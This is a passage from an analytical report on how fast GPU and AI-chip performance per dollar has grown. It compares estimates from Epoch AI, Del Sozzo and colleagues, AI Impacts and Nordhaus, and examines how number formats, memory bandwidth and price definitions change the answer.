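| 32-bit | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit, with sparsity support | 39.6% | 2.1 years |

The rows with sparsity support describe a best case, because many programs do not have zeros in the required pattern.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the most powerful chip of each year. These 18 chips gained speed faster than the whole range did, but their prices also rose faster, so their performance per dollar grew 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly. At 16 bits, their speed grew 69 percent a year and their prices 23 percent, which implies that performance per dollar grew 37 to 38 percent a year.

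#### Missing and uncertain prices

The results per dollar cover only 68 of the 102 chips, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found no launch prices for the rest. NVIDIA rarely announces an official price for its most powerful datacenter GPUs. Large customers and distributors negotiate bulk deals, so a single launch price only approximates what buyers pay.

Their figures can be used to check whether leaving out chips without prices skews the trend. Among the priced chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8 percent a year and prices grew 14.8 percent, which implies that speed grew 61.6 percent a year. Across all 102 chips, speed grew 62.3 percent a year, so the chips without prices improved at about the same rate as the others. This check doesn't test whether the recorded prices match what customers paid, which is the more serious uncertainty.

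These estimates also use current dollars, while most of Epoch AI's use constant dollars. US consumer prices rose roughly 2.5 percent a year over the period. Adjusted for inflation, growth in performance per dollar would be about 44 percent a year at 16 bits and 35 percent at 32 bits.

### Why the studies disagree

At 32 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar grew 31 percent a year, almost the same as the 30 percent they cite for Epoch AI. Speed grew much faster in their sample of NVIDIA datacenter chips, at 51 percent a year compared with 28 percent in Epoch AI's sample, but prices also grew much faster, which nearly offset the difference.

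At 16 bits, the gap remains even in performance per dollar, with growth of 41 percent a year compared with 30 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two explanations.

The measured trend depends partly on which chips are in the sample. Epoch AI's later hardware data covered about 170 devices of many kinds from several manufacturers. An unweighted trend gives a chip that few people bought the same weight as the H100. NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs do most of the world's AI computing but make up only part of such a sample.

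The studies also group a chip's circuits differently. Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary arithmetic circuits and to tensor cores, which shows how quickly each type improves but leaves out the jump in speed when AI work moves from one type to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both types into a single trend, reasoning that they share limited space on the chip, so a designer can shrink one to enlarge the other. The B300, for example, has very little 64-bit capability, which leaves more room for tensor cores.

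This choice matters because the jump was large. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread evenly over 18 years, that gain is about 14 percent a year. Without it, growth of 41 percent a year would have been about 24 percent. This calculation is rough, because a jump in the middle of a series affects a fitted trend more than the same gain spread evenly would.

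The combined trend better shows how much more AI arithmetic a dollar buys now than in 2007, since buyers did receive the tenfold gain. It is less useful for forecasting, because designers can add tensor cores to a chip only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they found will continue, since much of the progress came from techniques that may soon yield less, such as shorter number formats and multi-chip packages.

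#### The estimate by Baily and co-authors

In their work on generative AI and productivity, Martin Baily, David Byrne and two other economists found that the cost of a given amount of GPU computing fell about 24 percent a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The economists' data came from TechPowerUp, an online database of GPU specifications, and covered NVIDIA and AMD products of every class, from laptop chips to datacenter accelerators. They measured 32-bit speed without tensor cores.

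The two studies report similar improvements but measure them differently. A 24 percent fall in cost is a 32 percent gain in performance per dollar, almost the same as the 31 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues find at 32 bits.

Baily and his co-authors also report that speed grew 23 percent a year while prices fell 1 percent. If these are ordinary growth rates, performance per dollar rose 24 percent a year and the cost of a given level of performance fell only about 20 percent, less than the 24 percent decline they report. The three figures are consistent if they are logarithmic rates, because 23 and 1 then add up to 24. In that case, performance per dollar grew 27 percent a year and doubled in 2.9 years. Depending on the interpretation, the doubling time is between 2.5 and 3.2 years.

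The two studies differ much more on speed and price separately than on performance per dollar. In one, speed grew 23 percent a year and prices fell slightly, while in the other, speed grew 51 percent a year and prices rose 15 percent a year. The study with slower growth uses a database full of laptop and gaming chips, including many whose prices barely changed, and it leaves out tensor cores, which produced the largest jump in speed.

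Byrne and Kenneth Flamm took opposite sides in the dispute over Intel's prices. Each also co-wrote one of these GPU studies, but here their results for 32-bit performance per dollar are close.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

All the estimates so far treat each chip model as one data point. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate instead gives each chip a weight that depends on how much buyers spent on it. It covers 24 accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and uses estimates of how many units of each the companies sold in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter:

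performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The quarter's performance per dollar is all the computing performance sold divided by all the money spent on it. This equals the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which puts chips with different number formats on one scale.

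The last quarter of 2025 shows the effect of the weights. In the table below, an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |

The simple average of the six rows is 3.0, but the average weighted by spending is 2.3. The chips with the highest scores account for only about 5 percent of that spending. Their scores are also overstated compared with NVIDIA's, because Epoch AI prices them at roughly what Amazon and Google pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit margin.

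An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49 percent a year in constant dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The doubling time is 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3. This growth rate is faster than every estimate above except the Median Group's, AI Impacts' figures for fused multiply-adds, and the almost identical 16-bit best case with sparsity support.

#### A short window with one big step

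The growth was uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more performance per dollar on average than those bought in 2024, which offered 23 percent more than those bought in 2023.

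Twelve quarters therefore contain only one full change of hardware generation, and the estimated rate depends heavily on where the window begins and ends. Fitting all twelve of Epoch AI's published quarterly figures reproduces its estimate of 49 percent a year. Fitting only the first eight quarters gives 19 percent a year, and fitting only the last eight gives 83 percent. Comparing the first quarter directly with the last gives 40 percent.

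The stated interval probably understates this uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated it by bootstrap resampling, refitting the trend many times to random selections from the data. If the procedure treats quarters as independent, it overstates how much information they add, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices.

Growth had also nearly stopped again by the end of the series. The weighted average rose only about 2 percent from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, because Blackwell already dominated spending. If the series had continued for another year without a new generation, the measured growth rate would have been lower.

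US export rules had little effect on the overall growth rate. The H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China under those rules, had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for around a tenth of spending in 2024. It had disappeared from the figures by the end of 2025, which helped raise the average, but leaving it out of every quarter changes the growth rate only from 49 to about 51 percent.

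A longer comparison offers some support for the 49 percent figure. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, after inflation. That is also about 49 percent a year. However, the comparison involves only two chips, and part of the gain comes from the introduction of tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, and from the move to shorter number formats.

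Epoch AI ended the series in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so the 49 percent figure does not cover chips sold in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, but this does not show how much performance per dollar improved, because capacity also grows when buyers spend more.

### Does "two to three years" still hold?

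For 32-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 to 2.5 years across Epoch AI's 470 graphics cards, its 33 AI chips and NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, although the samples and prices differ. AI Impacts' estimates are slower, but they follow only the cheapest hardware and rest on less complete data. An average over fifteen years or more can hide changes of pace. Coyle and Hampton found that improvement in Epoch AI's 470 cards slowed after 2015 to a doubling every 3.7 years.

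For the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use, a doubling time of two years is closer to the central estimate than to the lower limit. The performance per dollar of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled in 2.0 years without sparsity support, and in slightly less time after adjusting for inflation. The estimate for purchases from 2023 to 2025 is shorter, at 1.7 years, but its uncertainty interval includes two years, and a single product generation accounts for most of the gain.

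A doubling time of about two years is therefore a better summary for current AI hardware than two to three years. Three years now looks too long for the chips that AI companies buy, and a figure well below two years would need evidence from more than one change of generation.

The table lists the main estimates. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals for the 2022 study and 90 percent intervals for the others.

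| Source | Chips and period | Number format | Price basis | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs to 2017 | 32-bit | Launch price | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | Later retail and resale price, constant dollars | 15% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit fused multiply-add | Later retail and resale price, constant dollars | 67% | 1.4 years |
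| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Purchase price | 33% (29–36) | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | Purchase price | 40% (25–57) | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit | Purchase price | 26% (22–31) | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | Launch or rental price, constant dollars | 39% (27–54) | 2.1 years |
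| Rahman, 2024 | Leading AI chips | 16- and 32-bit | Probably GPU with its share of the server, constant dollars | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Baily and co-authors | All classes of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 32-bit, no tensor cores | Database price | 24–32% | 2.5–3.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Launch price, current dollars | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | Launch price, current dollars | 31% | 2.5 years |
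| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | All, adjusted for number of bits | Estimated purchase price, constant dollars | 49% (36–66) | 1.7 years |

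## How much does the answer depend on what counts as performance and as price?

Published estimates of GPU price-performance growth range from 15 to 67 percent a year, partly because the studies cover different chips. Comparing only two chips removes that source of disagreement. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and GB300 of 2025 suit this comparison because NVIDIA publishes both chips' speeds in several number formats and Epoch AI has compared their prices. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys 1.6, 24 or 146 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on a P100, depending on which operations one counts.

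### One pair of chips, several growth rates

According to NVIDIA, the P100 card for standard servers performs 9.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 18.7 trillion at 16 bits. NVIDIA gives the GB300's figures for a rack of 72 chips, so they must be divided by 72 to get the speed of one chip. Most of the tensor-core figures also assume sparsity, and halving them gives the speed without it. At 16 bits, for example, the rack's 360,000 trillion operations per second come to 5,000 trillion per chip with sparsity and 2,500 trillion without.

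Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in constant dollars. Dividing each gain in speed by 5.5 gives the gain in speed per dollar, which the table shows as an annual rate over nine years. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity unless stated.

| What counts as performance | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Annual growth per dollar |
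|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.3-fold | 0.05-fold | −28% |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 9.3 | 83 | 9-fold | 1.6-fold | 6% |
| 32-bit, tensor cores if present | 9.3 | 1,250 | 134-fold | 24-fold | 43% |
| 16-bit | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134-fold | 24-fold | 43% |
| Shortest format on each chip (16-bit and 4-bit) | 18.7 | 15,000 | 802-fold | 146-fold | 74% |
| Shortest format, with sparsity | 18.7 | 20,000 | 1,070-fold | 194-fold | 80% |
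| Operations × bits per number | 299 | 60,000 | 201-fold | 37-fold | 49% |

Even at 32 bits, the answer depends on which circuits are counted, because the GB300 has two 32-bit speeds. Its ordinary circuits handle full 32-bit numbers, while its tensor cores use TF32, a format that covers the same range of magnitudes but keeps only about as many digits as a 16-bit number. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, so their 32-bit growth rate of 31 percent a year includes the jump to tensor cores. Across its hardware database, Epoch AI found that operations per second without tensor cores or shorter formats rose only about 20 percent a year, before any adjustment for price.

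The nine-year span is also approximate. The P100 card began shipping in the last quarter of 2016, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces PCI Express Tesla P100*, and the GB300 began shipping in mid-2025. A 37-fold gain works out to 53 percent a year over eight and a half years, compared with 49 percent over nine.

#### Total Processing Performance

The last row of the table uses the same measure as Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It is called Total Processing Performance (TPP) and comes from US export rules for AI chips:

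TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition. Regulators take the highest TPP among a chip's formats and ignore sparsity. If halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed, TPP is the same in every format.

The GB300 is an exception. Its TPP is 40,000 at both 16 and 8 bits but 60,000 at 4 bits, because NVIDIA made its 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as its 8-bit. Epoch AI's 200-fold performance gain depends on the 4-bit figure. At 8 or 16 bits the gain is 134-fold, or 24-fold per dollar.

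The same detail affects the 49 percent annual growth rate that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending at the end of that period. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, it has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the older, cheaper GB200. Counting the GB300 at 8 bits and leaving the other chips unchanged lowers the fitted growth rate to about 40 percent a year. On that basis, the GB300 offers about 12 percent less performance per dollar than the GB200.

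### Huang's law

The fastest published rate for AI chips is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It has no fixed wording. Epoch AI cites Huang's original version as a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90 percent a year. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column that used the name for a much weaker claim, that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years.

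In 2024, NVIDIA presented a thousandfold gain in performance over eight years. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the series starts with the P100 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second and ends with the B200 at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is a 1,053-fold increase, or 138 percent a year, which means doubling every 0.8 years.

That ratio is the product of three factors: 2 from sparsity, 4 from the move from 16 to 4 bits, and 132 from the gain in ordinary 16-bit speed. The last factor alone equals growth of 84 percent a year. Part of it comes from the introduction of tensor cores and from the B200 being two large chips in one package.

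Huang's law also leaves out price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data puts the GB200, which uses the same chip as the B200, at $33,000 to $42,000. That is about 6.5 times the P100's launch price, without adjusting for inflation. Dividing the 132-fold gain by 6.5 leaves a 20-fold gain per dollar, or 46 percent a year. This is close to the 41 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for NVIDIA's whole datacenter range at 16 bits.

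Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law rests on only five chips or chip generations and mixes number formats. They consider mixing formats questionable for describing past progress and wrong for forecasting, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. The law's rate of 138 percent is 65 percentage points above the highest rate they found for any measure.

NVIDIA's own breakdown supports part of this objection. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), attributes a factor of 16 in a thousandfold, ten-year gain in speed per chip to number formats, and the rest to more complex instructions, sparsity and better manufacturing. In a later talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) updated the total to 5,000-fold over twelve years, with a factor of 32 from formats. Without the contribution of formats, the two totals imply that speed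 per chip grew by 51 and 52 percent a year, instead of 100 and 103 percent.

#### How many bits are left

Moving from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, the two together would raise it by a factor of 4, or 17 percent a year over nine years. Shorter formats contributed a factor of 6 from the P100 to the GB300.

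Dally expects some further gains. He says designers can go well below four bits, and that arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each on average. But he concedes that the step from 32 to 16 bits was easy and the next one will be harder. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, reports that Dally expected the law to continue, with simpler number formats as one of several sources of progress.

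### When shorter numbers are a real saving

Shorter formats reduce the work the hardware does, rather than just changing how NVIDIA counts it. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's 2023 figures for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. Twelve 8-bit multipliers fit in the area of one 32-bit multiplier.

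The 74 percent rate in the table applies to buyers whose models perform as well with 4-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit, because they can do the same job with operations that cost far less. For buyers who need 16 bits throughout, the rate is 43 percent. TPP gives an intermediate rate because it weights each operation in proportion to its bits, but few buyers value operations that way.

Engineers have also made short numbers more accurate. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that adapts the format to their magnitude. Including the scale factor, each number averages 4.5 bits. Engineers also clip rare extreme values so that the 16 available levels cover the range where most numbers lie. According to Dally, optimal clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

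#### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a 2025 report from the US think tank IFP, leading AI companies were using 8-bit arithmetic more often than 4-bit in December 2025, even on Blackwell chips, which support both. Most training probably did not use 4-bit arithmetic at all. IFP had no evidence that anyone had exploited it at scale, but expected some companies to do so in 2026.

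Running a finished model requires less numerical precision than training one. Some companies have stored their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in 4 bits. This does not require a new chip. NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can get part of the benefit by storing weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8.

For training in 2025, the fairest shortest-format comparison is therefore between the P100 at 16 bits and the GB300 at 8. This gives a 49-fold gain in speed per dollar, or 54 percent a year. The choice of format has a larger effect over a single generation. IFP finds that the H200 offers 70 percent as much 8-bit speed per dollar as the B300, the standalone version of the chip in the GB300. The B300 therefore offers about 1.4 times as much speed per dollar at 8 bits, and about 4.3 times as much for a buyer who can use its 4-bit arithmetic.

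### When performance means memory

A chip also has to store a model and move its weights to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip can hold, and bandwidth is the amount it can move each second. The P100 holds 16 gigabytes and moves 732 gigabytes per second, while the GB300 holds about 278 gigabytes and moves 8,000 gigabytes per second. Per constant dollar, capacity grew about threefold in nine years (14 percent a year) and bandwidth only twofold (8 percent a year).

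Del Sozzo and colleagues find similarly slow growth across NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs. In current dollars, memory capacity per dollar grew 9 to 11 percent a year and bandwidth per dollar 5 to 8 percent, depending on the type of memory. For the most powerful chip of each year, both grew about 6 percent a year. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA adopted with the P100, more than doubled the bandwidth of its best datacenter GPUs. But chips with HBM also cost more, which cancelled most of the gain in bandwidth per dollar.

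Arithmetic speed has therefore grown faster than memory bandwidth. The P100 can do 26 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and the GB300 can do 312. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this ratio grew by 32.5 percent a year across NVIDIA's range.

#### Which workloads wait for memory

Training is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, and so is the first stage of answering a request, when a language model reads the prompt. The model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it once.

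Writing the answer is different, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the weights for each token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, fills 100 gigabytes. With a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, a GB300 can read the weights 80 times a second, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens per second. Each token requires about 200 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 80 tokens per second, that is about 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

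Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because it can read the weights once and produce a token for every user. In this example, arithmetic speed would become the limit at about 310 users. In practice, the chip also has to read stored data for each user's conversation, and serving users together does not reduce the amount it reads for each one.

For a company that serves long answers at high speed, bandwidth per dollar may be the better measure of price-performance. By that measure, Blackwell was hardly an improvement, since IFP finds that the H200 and B300 offer similar bandwidth per dollar.

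Measuring memory in bytes understates progress if models store numbers in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight needs a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit weight, so the twofold gain in bytes per dollar becomes an eightfold gain in weights per dollar, or 26 percent a year. However, much of that gain comes from better model compression, which also benefits older chips.

### Peak speed and finished tasks

Chips fall short of their peak speed partly because they wait for data, but also because of how the peak is calculated. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA uses the boost clock, a speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it draws too much power and overheats.

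Software determines how much of a chip's peak performance a user gets. Dally reports that engineers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of AI benchmarks in its first six months, without changing the hardware. A chip's measured price-performance can therefore depend as much on when someone tests it as on the chip itself.

His 2023 slides allow a rough comparison of peak and measured gains. Between 2020 and 2022, better software made the A100, the H100's predecessor, up to 2.5 times as fast in training benchmarks. An early H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been at first. Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 suggests that the new hardware alone made training about 2.7 times as fast, while the H100's peak speed was 3.2 times the A100's. Both benchmark figures are best cases, and the H100's software was still new, so tuning could easily close the gap.

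Peak figures overstate growth if newer chips reach a smaller fraction of their peak performance than older ones. This is plausible for some workloads because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed. If the fraction fell from 40 percent on the P100 to 30 percent on the GB300, the growth rate would drop from 49 percent to about 44 percent.

Nordhaus's figures for computers from the mid-1980s onward avoid this problem because they use benchmarks that time finished tasks, which already include memory delays and software improvements. Epoch AI's 2022 comparison lists his results as MIPS per dollar, although his index was not a simple count of instructions. This makes it harder to see how his results differ from those of studies based on specification sheets.

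Nordhaus's formulas for earlier machines also give a higher score to computers with longer words. Knight's formula subtracts 7 from the word length, so it cannot produce a valid score for a 4-bit machine. The older record therefore treats number formats more like a fixed-format measure or TPP than like Huang's law.

### What counts as the price

Changing the definition of price affects the growth rate only if it multiplies the cost of old and new chips by different factors. The table compares the P100 and GB300 under several definitions of price, with performance measured by TPP.

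| Price basis | GB300 cost relative to P100 | Gain per dollar | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 launch price, estimated GB300 price | 5.5 | 37-fold | 49% |
| Seller's price for the same P100 card | 4.3 | 47-fold | 53% |
| Seller's price for the faster P100 module | 3.3 | 53-fold | 56% |
| Full server or rack, per chip | 2.3–2.5 | 71- to 76-fold | about 61% |
| Purchase price plus five years of electricity | 5.5 | 37-fold | 49% |
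| Purchase price, with service life cut from six years to three | 5.5 | 18-fold | 38% |
| Purchase price in ordinary dollars | 7.6 | 26-fold | 44% |

#### Launch prices and actual prices

TechPowerUp gives the P100's launch price as $5,699, which is consistent with Epoch AI's price ratio. But Microway, which builds and sells servers, listed the same card at $7,374 before discounts in its *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis*, and charged $9,428 for a faster version that connects directly to other GPUs. The faster version is arguably the closer match for the GB300, which is also designed to work in a group.

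The GB300 has no list price. Epoch AI infers a range of $38,000 to $49,000 from analysts' estimates and reported deals, which gives growth of 51 percent a year at the low end and 47 percent at the high end. Even for the H100, reported prices ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. Huang's statement that NVIDIA had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper chips implies an average of $25,000 per chip.

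Prices for older chips are published ones, while those for newer chips are estimates of negotiated deals, and this change can also distort the trend. Epoch AI fills in release prices in its hardware database from news coverage and price archives.

#### Chips and servers

Buyers cannot use an AI chip without a server. In 2016, NVIDIA charged $129,000 for the DGX-1, a server with eight P100s (AIwire, 2016). That is about $16,100 per GPU, far more than the price of the chip alone. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $56,000 per GPU. The price per GPU of a complete system rose much less than the price of the chip, so performance per dollar grew about 61 percent a year based on system prices, compared with 49 percent based on chip prices.

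At HSBC's estimate of $3 million per rack, the rate is about 66 percent. These figures compare one manufacturer's list price with a reported deal and an analyst's estimate, so they are less reliable than a long series of server prices would be. They are still a useful check because Nordhaus also priced whole computers.

#### Electricity and service life

Electricity hardly affects the trend for this pair. The P100 card draws up to 250 watts and SemiAnalysis rates the GB300 at 1,400, so power use rose 5.6-fold, almost exactly as much as the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running either chip at full power for five years adds about 14 percent to its cost. Across NVIDIA's range, power use grew more slowly than price, so including electricity would raise the growth rate slightly.

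Service life could matter more if it has changed. Epoch AI considers three to six years typical. If the lifetime had fallen from six years to three between the P100 and the GB300, total operations per dollar would have grown only 38 percent a year. IFP expects developers to replace training chips sooner now that NVIDIA releases a new generation about once a year. But chips no longer used for training can still run finished models, so their service life may not get shorter.

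#### Inflation

Converting prices to constant dollars adds the inflation rate to the logarithmic growth rate. For the P100 and GB300, this adds about 3.5 percentage points a year. Switching from consumer prices to another index changes the result only by the difference between the two inflation rates, which is usually much smaller. Measuring prices against wages increased Nordhaus's total gain since 1850 tenfold, but raised his average growth rate by only about 1.5 points a year.

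## Is AI hardware slower than computing's historical rate?

AI hardware is getting cheaper more slowly than computers did between 1980 and 2006, but about as fast as they did in the 35 years before that and much faster than ordinary processors have since 2005. These comparisons use trends fitted to GPUs alone. Buyers who replaced ordinary processors with GPUs gained more than those trends show, because GPUs were already much cheaper for parallel arithmetic when AI developers adopted them.

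### The two records side by side

The table converts the main estimates to natural logarithmic rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues report some rates in current dollars, so the table adds 2.5 points a year to those rates for inflation.

| Series | Period | Logarithmic growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing in general** | | | | |
| Nordhaus, hand calculation to personal computers | 1850–2006 | 19% | 3.6 years | 7-fold |
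| Koh and Magee, record-setting machines | 1890–2004 | 31% | 2.2 years | 22-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 30% | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years | 40-fold |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.1 years | 600-fold |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 21% | 3.4 years | 8-fold |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | 1.4-fold |
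| **GPUs and AI chips** | | | | |
| Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 28% | 2.5 years | 17-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 30% | 2.3 years | 19-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 37% | 1.9 years | 39-fold |
| Epoch AI, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 40% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

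Another estimate supports the 16-bit figure. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a trend to the datacenter GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware database and finds that the price of 16-bit speed falls 30 percent a year. That is a 43 percent annual gain in performance per dollar, or 36 percent in logarithmic terms. The 30 percent fall in price is easy to confuse with the 30 percent gain that Epoch AI reported for leading AI chips in 2024. The difference between the 43 and 30 percent gains probably comes from tensor cores, which the cost model does not treat separately.

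### Period by period

AI chips have improved faster than the average rate for 1850 to 2006 on every measure in the table. That average is low because it includes nearly a century in which the cost of a computation hardly fell.

The comparison with 1945 to 1980 depends on the number format. At 16 bits, NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs match the 37 percent rate almost exactly. At 32 bits, they are 7 to 9 percentage points slower, which compounds to a slightly more than twofold shortfall over a decade. The 32-bit comparison is arguably fairer to the older machines, which did not gain speed by using shorter numbers.

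At the average rate from 1980 to 2006, a dollar bought 600 times as much computing after ten years. At the rates in the table, AI chips would take between 16 and 23 years to achieve the same gain. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for 2023 to 2025 is 51 percent in logarithmic terms, well below the 64 percent for 1980 to 2006. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, the price falls faster when each GPU is counted at its shortest number format, but the decline of 41 percent a year, or 53 percent in logarithmic terms, is still slower than the historical rate.

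Part of this gap may come from measuring older computers in instructions instead of floating-point operations. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that a computer's FLOP/s rises with its MIPS to the power of 0.89. If Nordhaus's index behaves like MIPS, his 64 percent becomes about 57 percent in FLOP/s, and his 37 percent becomes 33 percent.

Only the CPU figures for 2005 onward cover the same years as the GPU data, and over those years AI hardware clearly improved faster. In Coyle and Hampton's analysis, GPUs slowed after 2015 to a logarithmic rate of 19 percent, but CPUs averaged 3 percent. Without the floating-point speed test, on which CPUs got worse, their rate is still only 9 percent.

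### Which period the claim refers to

People who call AI hardware slow are usually comparing it with the decades before about 2005. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported for AI Impacts that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years "over the last couple of decades", but was now taking about twelve years to do so. A tenfold gain in four years is a logarithmic rate of 58 percent a year, close to Nordhaus's rate after 1980.

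Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, which Epoch AI quotes, uses a similar baseline. Cotra expected performance per dollar to double every 2.5 years. She described this as slower than Moore's law, which had fitted well until the mid-2000s, but faster than the rate between 2008 and 2018, when doubling took three to four years.

AI hardware is getting cheaper more slowly than computers did by this baseline, but the gap is smaller than it looked in 2017. In Grace's figures, the historical rate is three times the recent one. It is about 1.6 times the 16-bit rate for NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs.

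Later data do not support AI Impacts' broader claim that GPUs also improved more slowly than computing's 75-year trend. AI Impacts estimated that GPUs took 10 to 16 years to achieve a tenfold gain, compared with eight years for the long-term trend. Epoch AI's 470 GPUs took 8.2 years, almost the same as the long-term trend, and NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs took 6.3 years at 16-bit precision.

Epoch AI's 2022 study estimates that GPU FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. It compares this with a doubling time of 2.32 years for CPUs since 1940 and one of 1.6 years from the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study. GPUs could therefore appear to be improving at about the historical rate or much more slowly, depending on the baseline.

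### Joining an H100 to Nordhaus's series

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, but his method also applies to newer chips. The calculation below is original to this report and compares a 2006 personal computer with an H100 bought in 2025, so it includes the switch from CPUs to GPUs.

1. **Cost in 2006.** A million computations cost about $6 × 10^−11, so a dollar bought 1.7 × 10^16 computations. At Nordhaus's rough conversion of 475 computations to one floating-point operation, that is 3.5 × 10^13 operations.
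2. **Price of the H100.** Epoch AI puts it at $26,000 in 2025. Assuming that general prices rose 2.5 percent a year, or 60 percent in total, this is about $16,250 in 2006 dollars.
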